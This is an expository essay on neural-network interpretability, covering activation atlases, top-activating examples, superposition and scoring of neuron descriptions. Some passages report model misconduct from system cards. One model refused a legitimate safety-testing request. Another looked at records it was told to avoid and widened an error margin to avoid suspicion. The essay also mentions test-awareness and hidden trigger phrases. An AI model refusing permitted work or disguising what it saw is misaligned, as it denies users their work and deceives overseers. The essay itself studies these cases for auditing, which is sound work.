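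But gradient ascent can also produce physically impossible combinations, where the network may behave unpredictably, and Roxlo and Reece admit that interpreting the plots was sometimes more art than science. They therefore checked one of their interpretations against the simulated collisions. In a harder version of the task, they suspected that the network was partly detecting stops recoiling against an extra jet. The collisions it rated most stop-like did tend to have a more energetic extra jet, although the network seemed to select mainly on missing momentum. The simple variables also worked less well in this version, because the neuron that Roxlo and Reece studied used most of the 19 inputs. An analyst could do the same with customer records, using artificial customers to form a hypothesis about what a neuron responds to and real ones to test it.

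### From single observations to a map of a layer

Tracing observations one at a time, or in groups chosen beforehand, can miss patterns that nobody thought to look for. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Shan Carter and colleagues, introduced activation atlases, which are meant to show everything that a layer commonly does. To make one for InceptionV1, the researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded all of a layer's channels at one randomly chosen position in each photograph. Each record was a list of perhaps 512 numbers. A program then arranged the records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the records in each cell, and made an image to represent each average.

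In the atlas for a middle layer, animal heads blend into fur, then into legs, bare ground, beaches and water. The researchers estimated which classes each cell supports. One cell supported "great white shark" but looked like the red stitching on a baseball, apparently because the same combination of channels responds to the stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as a great white shark.

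The researchers tested dozens of such patches on 1,000 photographs per class, and about two times out of five the patch changed the answer to the intended class. This is better evidence than most of the findings from ActiVis or SUMMIT, because the researchers used the atlas to make a prediction and then checked it. But they chose the pairs of classes by hand, and they say that not every comparison reveals such a patch.

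Averaging discards differences between the records in a cell. Suppose a cell contains records from two photographs, one with activations of 4 and 0 on two channels and the other with 0 and 4. The average is 2 and 2, a combination that neither photograph produced, and the image constructed from it may show something that was never in the network's input. Large cells can therefore hide distinct patterns. A cell's estimated support for a class is also an average, so a pattern that raises support for "streetcar" next to buildings and lowers it next to water may seem to have no effect. Because the atlas uses only one position from each photograph, it also can't show which patterns occur together in the same one.

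Atlases of even slightly different models are hard to compare because nothing fixes where a pattern lands on the map. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a fixed set of features derived from a panel of reference models. It describes every new model in terms of these features and separately reports whatever they do not cover.

### Features that developers find in transcripts

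AI developers now search from observations to units when they check language models for unwanted behaviour. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic researchers usually find transcripts in which a model does something worrying and then identify the important sparse autoencoder features active in them. This is difficult because a sparse autoencoder gives a separate set of features for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, and many of these features concern syntax or particular words.

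One solution is to rank and filter the features. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares ways of uncovering hidden behaviour in language models, ran a model on 50 prompts and kept the 50 features with the largest activations at each token. A second model then discarded features about low-level properties such as syntax, and skipped tokens whose remaining features did not form a coherent group. This makes the list easier to read, but it favours features that fit together, whether or not they affect the model's answer.

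Another solution is to average the model's internal state over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. Anthropic's researchers tried this on a model that had wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. As in the atlases, averaging gave a better overview but lost detail. A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of a turn in 77% of cases. But when it had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

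The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, contains a typical case. The model refused to help a researcher make safety tests harder for the tested model to recognise, although the request was legitimate. Features for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour were already active while the model was processing the request. Anthropic concluded that the model refused because it classified the request as harmful. The researchers also considered whether the model's stated reasons were a cover story, but found no additional features for concealment or false excuses where it gave them.

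They checked this with an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Its descriptions mentioned a harmful request that required refusal, which agreed with the features. Another description mentioned malware, which the request did not involve, so the oracle evidently got some details wrong. The oracle also reads the same activations as the autoencoder, so their agreement is better evidence that the activations are described correctly than that they caused the refusal.

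In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic compared different moments in one transcript. An early version of the model had instructions not to look at certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it wrote an overly broad search and saw the answer. No worrying features were active as it wrote the search, which suggests that the breadth was accidental. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion followed when the model widened its margin of error to make the result look less exact. The earlier part of the transcript serves as a control because it shows that these features were not active throughout.

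The same card compares two groups of turns using verbal descriptions of activations instead of autoencoder features. The model showed signs of taking the situation for a test in 7.6% of turns from Anthropic's behavioural tests, compared with seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from ordinary use inside the company. The second figure provides a baseline for judging whether 7.6% is unusual. However, the groups differ in other ways, and Anthropic notes that false signs may be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

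The card also uses emotion vectors, which are directions in activation space associated with particular emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions the interpretations because the card does not report results from its two main sets of tools together for the episodes most relevant to safety. This leaves open whether the activations reflect something that works like an emotion or only the kind of situation the model is in.

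Audits could also use a control from robotics. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares three ways of ranking the features of a model that controls a robot: by how much their activation changes at important events, by their average activation around those events, and by their average activation over the whole task. It also includes a list of active features in random order. A ranking is useful only if it does better than this list at finding features that influence the robot's behaviour. An analyst auditing a language model could likewise pick active features at random from the same transcript and check whether readers find an equally convincing explanation in them.

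## What a neuron's strongest examples reveal and hide

Auditors who list the neurons or features active in a transcript still have to describe what each one responds to. Experienced researchers can look at the same top-activating examples for years and then change their minds about what the examples have in common.

### The cat and car neuron

The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 (neuron 55 in layer 4e) of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They presented it as polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things. If most neurons were like this, an analyst would learn very little about what the network had found in a photograph by listing the neurons that the photograph excited.

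In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, retracted this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had seen the neuron's grid of cats and cars hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing the pictures might share. He settled on a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the passage along with a broader claim, that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect one pose across cars, dogs and other objects.

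Further pictures support the new reading. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't excite it.

An older explainer, *What are polysemantic neurons*, described a suitable test for whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars really tracks "sleekness". If it does, images generated to excite it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. The explainer reported that researchers had tried this on neurons like that one and found only cats and cars. Other sleek things may have been missing because generating images finds what excites a neuron most. If a bullet train excites the neuron somewhat less than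 a cat does, no bullet train will appear, however many images the researchers generate.

The top examples alone could not have settled the question. Suppose there are three candidate explanations, with these invented activations:

| Image | Detects V shapes | Detects cats and cars | Detects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face or angled car front | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cat or car with a rounded outline | 1 | 10 | 6 |
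| Bullet train or pool-table corner | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Snail's shell | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top-activating examples all belong in the top row, where the explanations agree. The bullet train and the pool table are evidence against the neuron detecting only cats and cars. The snail's shell and the dobermann are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither is a cat or a car and every explanation predicts a low activation for them. Inhibition by round shapes is better evidence, since a neuron that detects only cats and cars should not respond to circles. A picture of a cat with a round face would be the most useful, because the explanations predict different activations for it.

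HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. The revised explanation is closest to the last column. The 2020 observation therefore still holds, and the dispute is over the word "unrelated".

### The same neuron in different datasets

A neuron's top-activating examples also depend on which collection of text the analyst searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) searched several collections, including Quora questions, Wikipedia articles and books, for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences would share an obvious theme in one collection and a different but equally obvious theme in another. An analyst with only one collection would have named the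 neuron confidently, with no way of noticing that the theme changed elsewhere.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed two causes. First, any collection of text contains only a small fraction of the sentences possible in English, so it may lack the concept that would unite a neuron's examples. Second, similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. They found the same illusion for directions that combine many neurons.

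A theme among a neuron's ten top sentences is weak evidence about what the neuron computes, because a direction chosen at random might have produced a theme too. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Norway are Arctic fishing ports and the northernmost villages in Italy are German-speaking and Alpine, but fishing and speaking German aren't part of what "north" means.

The problem seen in BERT, a 2018 model, still affects current models, some of which sort the data before it reaches a neuron. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, the neurons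 looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens without the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not hold for every mixture-of-experts model, since in some the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

The choice of data matters most when the analyst is looking for rare behaviour. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one aim of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it in use. Suppose a neuron responds moderately to questions about dates and very strongly to a secret phrase that makes the model misbehave. If the phrase is not in the dataset, every top example will be a question about dates, and a description based on those examples will be accurate for all the text anyone has checked but will miss the phrase.

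### Superposition and its rival

Researchers have mostly explained mixed neurons by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one hypothesis about its cause. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the main account of the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely.

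A small example shows why a network might do this. Suppose it has two neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative, and must keep track of three concepts. It can give each concept a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only concept 1 is present, the neurons output (1, 0). A later layer measures each concept by multiplying this pair by the concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. This gives 1 for concept 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. A rectified linear unit turns the negative values into zero, so the result is exactly right. If concepts 1 and 2 occur together, the neurons output (0.5, 0.87) and the later layer gets 0.5 for each, half the correct value. But if each concept is present in 1% of observations, independently of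 the others, concept 1 occurs alone in about 98% of the observations that contain it. The network can therefore represent a third concept with only occasional errors.

On this account, the concepts that share a neuron are close to arbitrary, except that they must be unlikely to occur together. Looking harder for what cats and cars have in common would therefore waste the analyst's time. It would be better to recover the directions, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

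Mixed neurons don't prove superposition, though. A network with two neurons and only two concepts could use the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its first neuron would respond to both concepts even though each could have had its own neuron. A neuron may also look mixed because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on the same post imagines a unit that goes up when a system gets warmer and also, sometimes, when two separate gases mix. The unit tracks entropy, but someone who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic.

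Cammarata's own explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron in training comes to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would find no connection between them.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural changes like those later networks adopted to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were, although the model size and training data stayed the same. If the neurons had combined unrelated things because the network had run out of room, these changes should not have helped so much. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes.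 He reports that the smaller ones used broader categories, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car, rather than starting to combine unrelated things.

He also no longer stands by the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right form. Losing this famous example does not affect the argument from the toy models, and an image classifier with 1,000 classes may need far fewer concepts than a language model does.

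### Counting neurons with one main job

Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, in which roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Counting poles is reasonable in a model whose neurons output large values of either sign, but it gives a more favourable figure than counting neurons. A neuron that responded to dogs with positive values and to tax law with negative ones would count as two clean poles. In the example with three concepts, the first neuron's positive pole responds only to concept 1, and the second neuron's poles respond only to concept 2 and only to concept 3. Three of the four poles are therefore clean, and only the first neuron's negative pole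 is mixed, even though the network is in superposition by construction. A network with thousands of concepts would have a smaller share of clean poles, but a high share can't rule out superposition by itself.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations, the depth of the layer, and what the analyst accepts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

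Many readers compared the 90% with a figure from 2023. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. thezvi points out that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement, because the models and the units are different.

A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the rise. But the criterion has also changed. In 2023 a neuron passed if a short, automatically written description accounted for more than half of the variation in its activations. A neuron with one clear meaning can fail that test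 if the description is poor or covers only the strongest responses. We can't tell from the two percentages how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from an easier criterion.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting. But he thinks the essay is too loose in defining a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

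This is a serious objection, because with a loose enough definition every neuron has one meaning. A person can always find a phrase that covers a given set of pictures, and a language model asked for one will almost always supply it. The history of how the "iy" neuron developed explains why it responds to "do it yourself", but an analyst who knew only about "iy" and "diy" could not have been sure that it had this further response, or that it had no others. A meaning that people can recognise only after seeing all the examples is of little use in an audit. The same reasoning weakens the result on smaller versions of InceptionV1, since whether a neuron responds to a broad category or a mixture depends on the same judgement.

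The V-shape explanation does rather well by this standard because it led to pictures that nobody had associated with the neuron. An explanation of another neuron, which thezvi quotes from the essay, also does well. That neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Cammarata expected an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr", which was evidence that the neuron was responding to "pr" there too.

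Goodfire's later technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), makes a more modest claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier parts of the network drive the neuron and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This partly answers Nanda, because the grouping no longer depends on whether a person sees a resemblance between two texts. But they also write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which concedes part of his point.

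Nanda also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. This objection would hold even if every neuron had one meaning. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Each set of top-activating examples covers only one neuron, so it can't show what a combination of neurons means.

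### What weak activations carry

Top-activating examples are a very small sample. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In a million tokens, 30,000 are above the 97th percentile. An analyst who reads the top 20 sees one in 1,500 of these, all from the extreme end.

Such a sample can easily miss a second meaning. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Suppose that such a mode accounted for 1% of a neuron's strong activations. Even an analyst who drew 20 strong activations at random would have a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of seeing none from that mode. If the mode's activations were also somewhat weaker than the rest, the top 20 would never include one.

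In Cammarata's experience, a neuron's weaker activations are mostly for things related to what activates it most strongly. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The Titanic neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions, until he noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this connection because it analyzed only the text before each token.

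*Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, covers the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. The researchers took images from different activation levels and sorted them by what they showed. Weak activations came from edges and angles, which are a natural extension of detecting curves, and the researchers concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare. This is the right way to defend a claim that a neuron has one meaning, but it takes far more work than looking at a grid of top examples, and curves are easier to recognise than most of what a language model represents.

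Work at Anthropic suggests that a neuron's clean top examples may hide a mixture at lower activations. In 2022, researchers there tried to discourage superposition with an activation function that amplifies the strongest neurons in a layer and suppresses the rest. More neurons became interpretable at first glance, but performance suffered until the researchers added a step that rescales the layer's outputs to a standard spread. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes their later suspicion that this step let superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations".

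A small example shows why the suspicion is plausible. A layer of four neurons might output 3.5, 0, 0 and 0 for one token and 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 for another. Rescaling each set to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one gives about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6 both times. The next part of the network therefore receives the same numbers for both tokens, even though the second would never be among the first neuron's top examples.

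Researchers therefore have to measure how much weak activations matter in each model. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, removing the weakest 92% of activations in the experts raised the error by only 2.9%, which suggests that most of them matter little there. They could still matter in the rare cases that an auditor might care about most, because those cases barely affect an average over ordinary text.

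### What a neuron adds to the output

All of these readings describe what excites a neuron. Two researchers at Anthropic looked at its effect instead. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from the fact that a neuron in a language model can only ever add multiples of one fixed list of numbers to the hidden state:

$$\text{addition of neuron } j = a_j(x)\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

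Here $a_j(x)$ is the activation and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the neuron's list of outgoing weights, which is the same for every text. If two texts both produce positive activations, the neuron pushes the hidden state in the same direction for both, however little they seem to have in common. A negative activation pushes it in the opposite direction.

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this helps. It contributes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks like a bizarre mixture of computer security and the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. The automatic description that Choi and colleagues produced from its activations doesn't mention John.

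Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to study neurons directly, but it answers a different question from Cammarata's audit. The figure is a share of cases, not of neurons or poles, and the "John" neuron passes even though it responds to unrelated things. A sceptic might also say that a name shared by a hacking tool and an evangelist is a word, not a concept. The distinction may not matter much to an analyst who wants to know how a neuron affected a particular answer, but it matters a good deal to one who wants to know what the model detected in a text, because the activation alone doesn't show whether the text concerned a Gospel or a password cracker.

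They also studied how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A short list of the most strongly activated neurons would therefore leave out much of what produces the answer, even if every label on it were right.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by combining top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and what each neuron adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The top-activating passages were clearly useful, but they were one of three sources of evidence, and the researchers then tested the chosen neurons on text.

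## Whether strong examples let people and models predict a neuron

Someone who understands what a neuron responds to should be able to predict its activation on a new input. Top-activating examples can therefore be tested without deciding what counts as one meaning. The experimenter shows a person a neuron's strongest examples, then two new inputs, and asks which activates the neuron more. Guessing gives the right answer half the time. The test can also use a language model instead of a person, and a written description instead of the examples.

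### Predictions by people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of this kind on units in the middle of a network. They used channels of InceptionV1 and averaged each channel's activation over all positions in the image. In the main version, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. These examples were either photographs or artificial images made by gradient ascent. Participants then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, strongly activated the channel.

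Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with artificial images. Without any examples, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people familiar with image networks did no better than people who weren't, and a single strong photograph gave 73% accuracy. Artificial images were less useful than photographs for predicting a unit's response to other photographs, even though they are meant to isolate what the unit responds to.

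Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task as easy as they could, and a participant can succeed at it without knowing what causes the activation. For the channel whose strongest images all show a dog with a tennis ball, anyone who has seen those images will pick a new photograph of a dog with a ball over one with neither, whether the channel detects dogs or balls.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test that separates the two. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different square in each, one chosen to lower the activation as much as possible and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel strongly. Someone who knows that a channel detects dogs should expect covering a ball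 in the photograph to make little difference.

The 323 participants, recruited online, chose correctly 60% of the time without examples and about 67% of the time with either artificial images or photographs. Blurring the photographs everywhere except the most important patch did not clearly improve accuracy. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gave 63% accuracy without any information about the channel. The squares had a fixed size, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Still, two of the researchers who had designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants. Strong examples therefore help people recognise similar photographs much more than they help them find which part of a photograph causes the response.

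Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the easier test again on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80% for every network. Networks with up to 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), or trained on 400 million images, were no easier to predict.

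They then made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks. The examples stayed the same, but the new photographs came from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were artificial images. The new photographs still activated the units strongly, because only about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million lie above the 99th percentile. Units that people predicted well in the easy version were often hard to predict in this one.

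One possible explanation is that the less extreme photographs activated the units for a different reason. Zimmermann and colleagues thought this unlikely because the activations formed one smooth distribution without a separate peak at the top. But a unit with two meanings could produce the same distribution if the activations for each meaning overlapped.

### An automatic score for image networks

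Testing every unit in GoogLeNet with people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to a person. For a new photograph $q$ and a set $E$ of $K$ examples, it averages the similarities $f$:

$$s(q,E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in E} f(q,e)$$

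It then works out how much closer the photograph is to the strong examples $E^+$ than to the weak ones $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

If $q^+$ is the strongly activating photograph and $q^-$ the weakly activating one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}$$

The constant $k$ adjusts the scale to match human accuracy. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.7 to the strong examples and 0.4 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so with $k = 6$ the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-2.4})$, or about 0.92.

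Across the units that people had already judged, the correlation between the score and human accuracy was 0.80. The highest possible value was about 0.82 because the human results were noisy. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick the units in two networks that should be easiest and hardest to predict, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as expected.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The average score per network ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores. This agrees with the smaller human study, in which newer networks were no more predictable than older ones.

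The program does well by comparing only how images look, without the network's weights or any information about what any unit computes. People may therefore be solving the easy test in a similar way, and a high score mainly shows that a unit's strongest images look alike and differ from its weakest ones. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate.

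### Descriptions written by language models

For text, researchers usually test a written description instead of the examples themselves. The standard procedure comes from the 2023 OpenAI project on GPT-2 XL, which Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examine in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*:

1. Give a stronger language model, in this case GPT-4, the neuron's top-activating passages with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
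2. Give GPT-4 only the description and a set of passages, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_i$ and the real ones $a_i$, where $m_{\hat a}$ and $m_a$ are their averages:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i (\hat a_i - m_{\hat a})(a_i - m_a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - m_{\hat a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - m_a)^2}}$$

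A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations. The strongest activations dominate the score. If the real values on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 8, predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 8 score 0.97, although they miss one of the two nonzero activations.

About 1,700 of GPT-2 XL's roughly 300,000 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. This result is mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 XL and the model that described its neurons are both old.

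Some newer work uses a simpler score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines as the share of $M$ new passages that a language model classifies correctly:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the unit is active on passage $m$ and 0 if it isn't, $\hat y_m$ is the language model's prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when the two agree.

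Ordinary neurons can still do badly on this test. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from their top-activating passages, then judged whether each neuron was active on 20 new passages, half of which activated it. It was right 56.5% of the time for a small ordinary model, barely better than guessing, and 86.6% for a model that lets only a few neurons be active at once. It was right 66.7% of the time for an equally wide model without this limit, so most of the improvement came from the limit.

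The low figure for ordinary neurons need not conflict with Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles have one main job, because the neurons come from different models and GPT-4o-mini is weak at describing neurons by current standards.

### Which examples to use

The simplest way to choose examples is to take the five or ten strongest passages, but these can easily miss a second meaning. MaxAct\* gives more variety by drawing 15 passages from the strongest 1,000. But *Circuit Insights* used it to search 2.3 billion tokens, so the strongest 1,000 are still only one activation for every 2.3 million tokens.

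The same paper also samples from the whole range. It divides a unit's activations into 20 bins and gives each activation in a bin of size $n_b$ the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{n_b^{0.9}}$$

so that the many weak activations don't crowd out the few strong ones. If one bin holds 10,000 activations and another holds 10, the first initially has only about twice the second's chance of supplying an example. With equal weights it would have 1,000 times the chance.

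The paper argues that sampling the whole range gives a more faithful picture of a unit, but its experiments don't isolate the effect of the sampling rule. The whole-range descriptions used 24 million tokens, about one-hundredth of the text available to MaxAct\*, and also used information about which earlier parts of the model had caused each activation. They were competitive with MaxAct\* and sometimes better. The best results came from combining the same causal information with the strongest examples in the larger collection. All of these tests used transcoder features, which are units from a second network that imitates a layer. The paper considers top examples more sensible for neurons, because neurons' weaker activations are often noisy.

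Scores also depend on the passages used. The GPT-2 XL project scored descriptions on five passages with top activations and five random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores were significantly lower on random passages alone, although its features still did better than the units it compared them with. Descriptions of strong examples evidently predict other strong examples better than they predict ordinary behaviour.

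### Neurons with several meanings

A single description works poorly for a neuron that responds to several different things. In *NeuronScope*, GPT-4o describes the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and splits what it wrote into separate conditions, and a clustering program groups similar conditions. GPT-4o then rewrites the description of one condition from each group up to five times. Each time, it proposes eight versions and keeps the one whose predicted activations correlate best with the real ones.

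The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. The study covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each chosen layer, so these figures may not hold for typical neurons. Rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for instance from 0.452 to 0.550 in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B.

This gain is measured against the same method without rewriting, so it doesn't show that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. If the same passages were used to choose between versions and to compute the final score, part of the gain could come from picking, out of up to 40 versions, one that scored well by chance.

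The number of groups is also a poor count of a neuron's meanings. For one Llama neuron, all six final descriptions concern programming code, and two of them concern the start of a comment. The first draft for the same neuron described words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", which the final descriptions omit. The procedure can therefore split one meaning into several and lose another.

### Descriptions from weights

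Another way to avoid depending on the strongest examples is to start from the neuron's weights, which don't change with the text. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced a method called ROTATE, which multiplies a neuron's list of weights by the matrix $\mathbf{U}$ that the model uses to turn its hidden state into scores for possible next tokens. This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. If a few numbers are far larger than the rest, the weights probably relate to a specific concept. ROTATE measures this with kurtosis, a statistic that increases when a distribution has a few extreme values.

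For a neuron with several meanings, the pattern is blurred. ROTATE therefore looks for directions $\mathbf{v}$ that are close to the neuron's weights $\mathbf{w}$ but have higher kurtosis, by minimising

$$L = -\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{v}\mathbf{U})\bigr) + 1 - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The first term rewards a sharp pattern, and the rest penalises directions that point away from the original weights. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After finding a direction, the method hides its most prominent tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. A language model then describes each direction and combines the descriptions. The search needs no text, but the language model is also given top-activating passages along with the tokens, so the final descriptions still depend partly on strong examples.

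Avrahamy and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of Choi and colleagues on 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model was given a passage that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. ROTATE's descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons on passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation. ROTATE nearly tied with another method, which combined top passages with the tokens closest to the neuron's weights, on the top 100 passages and did better on lower-ranked ones. This supports the idea that descriptions based on the strongest examples miss weaker responses, although even the 500th passage in a large collection activates the neuron unusually strongly.

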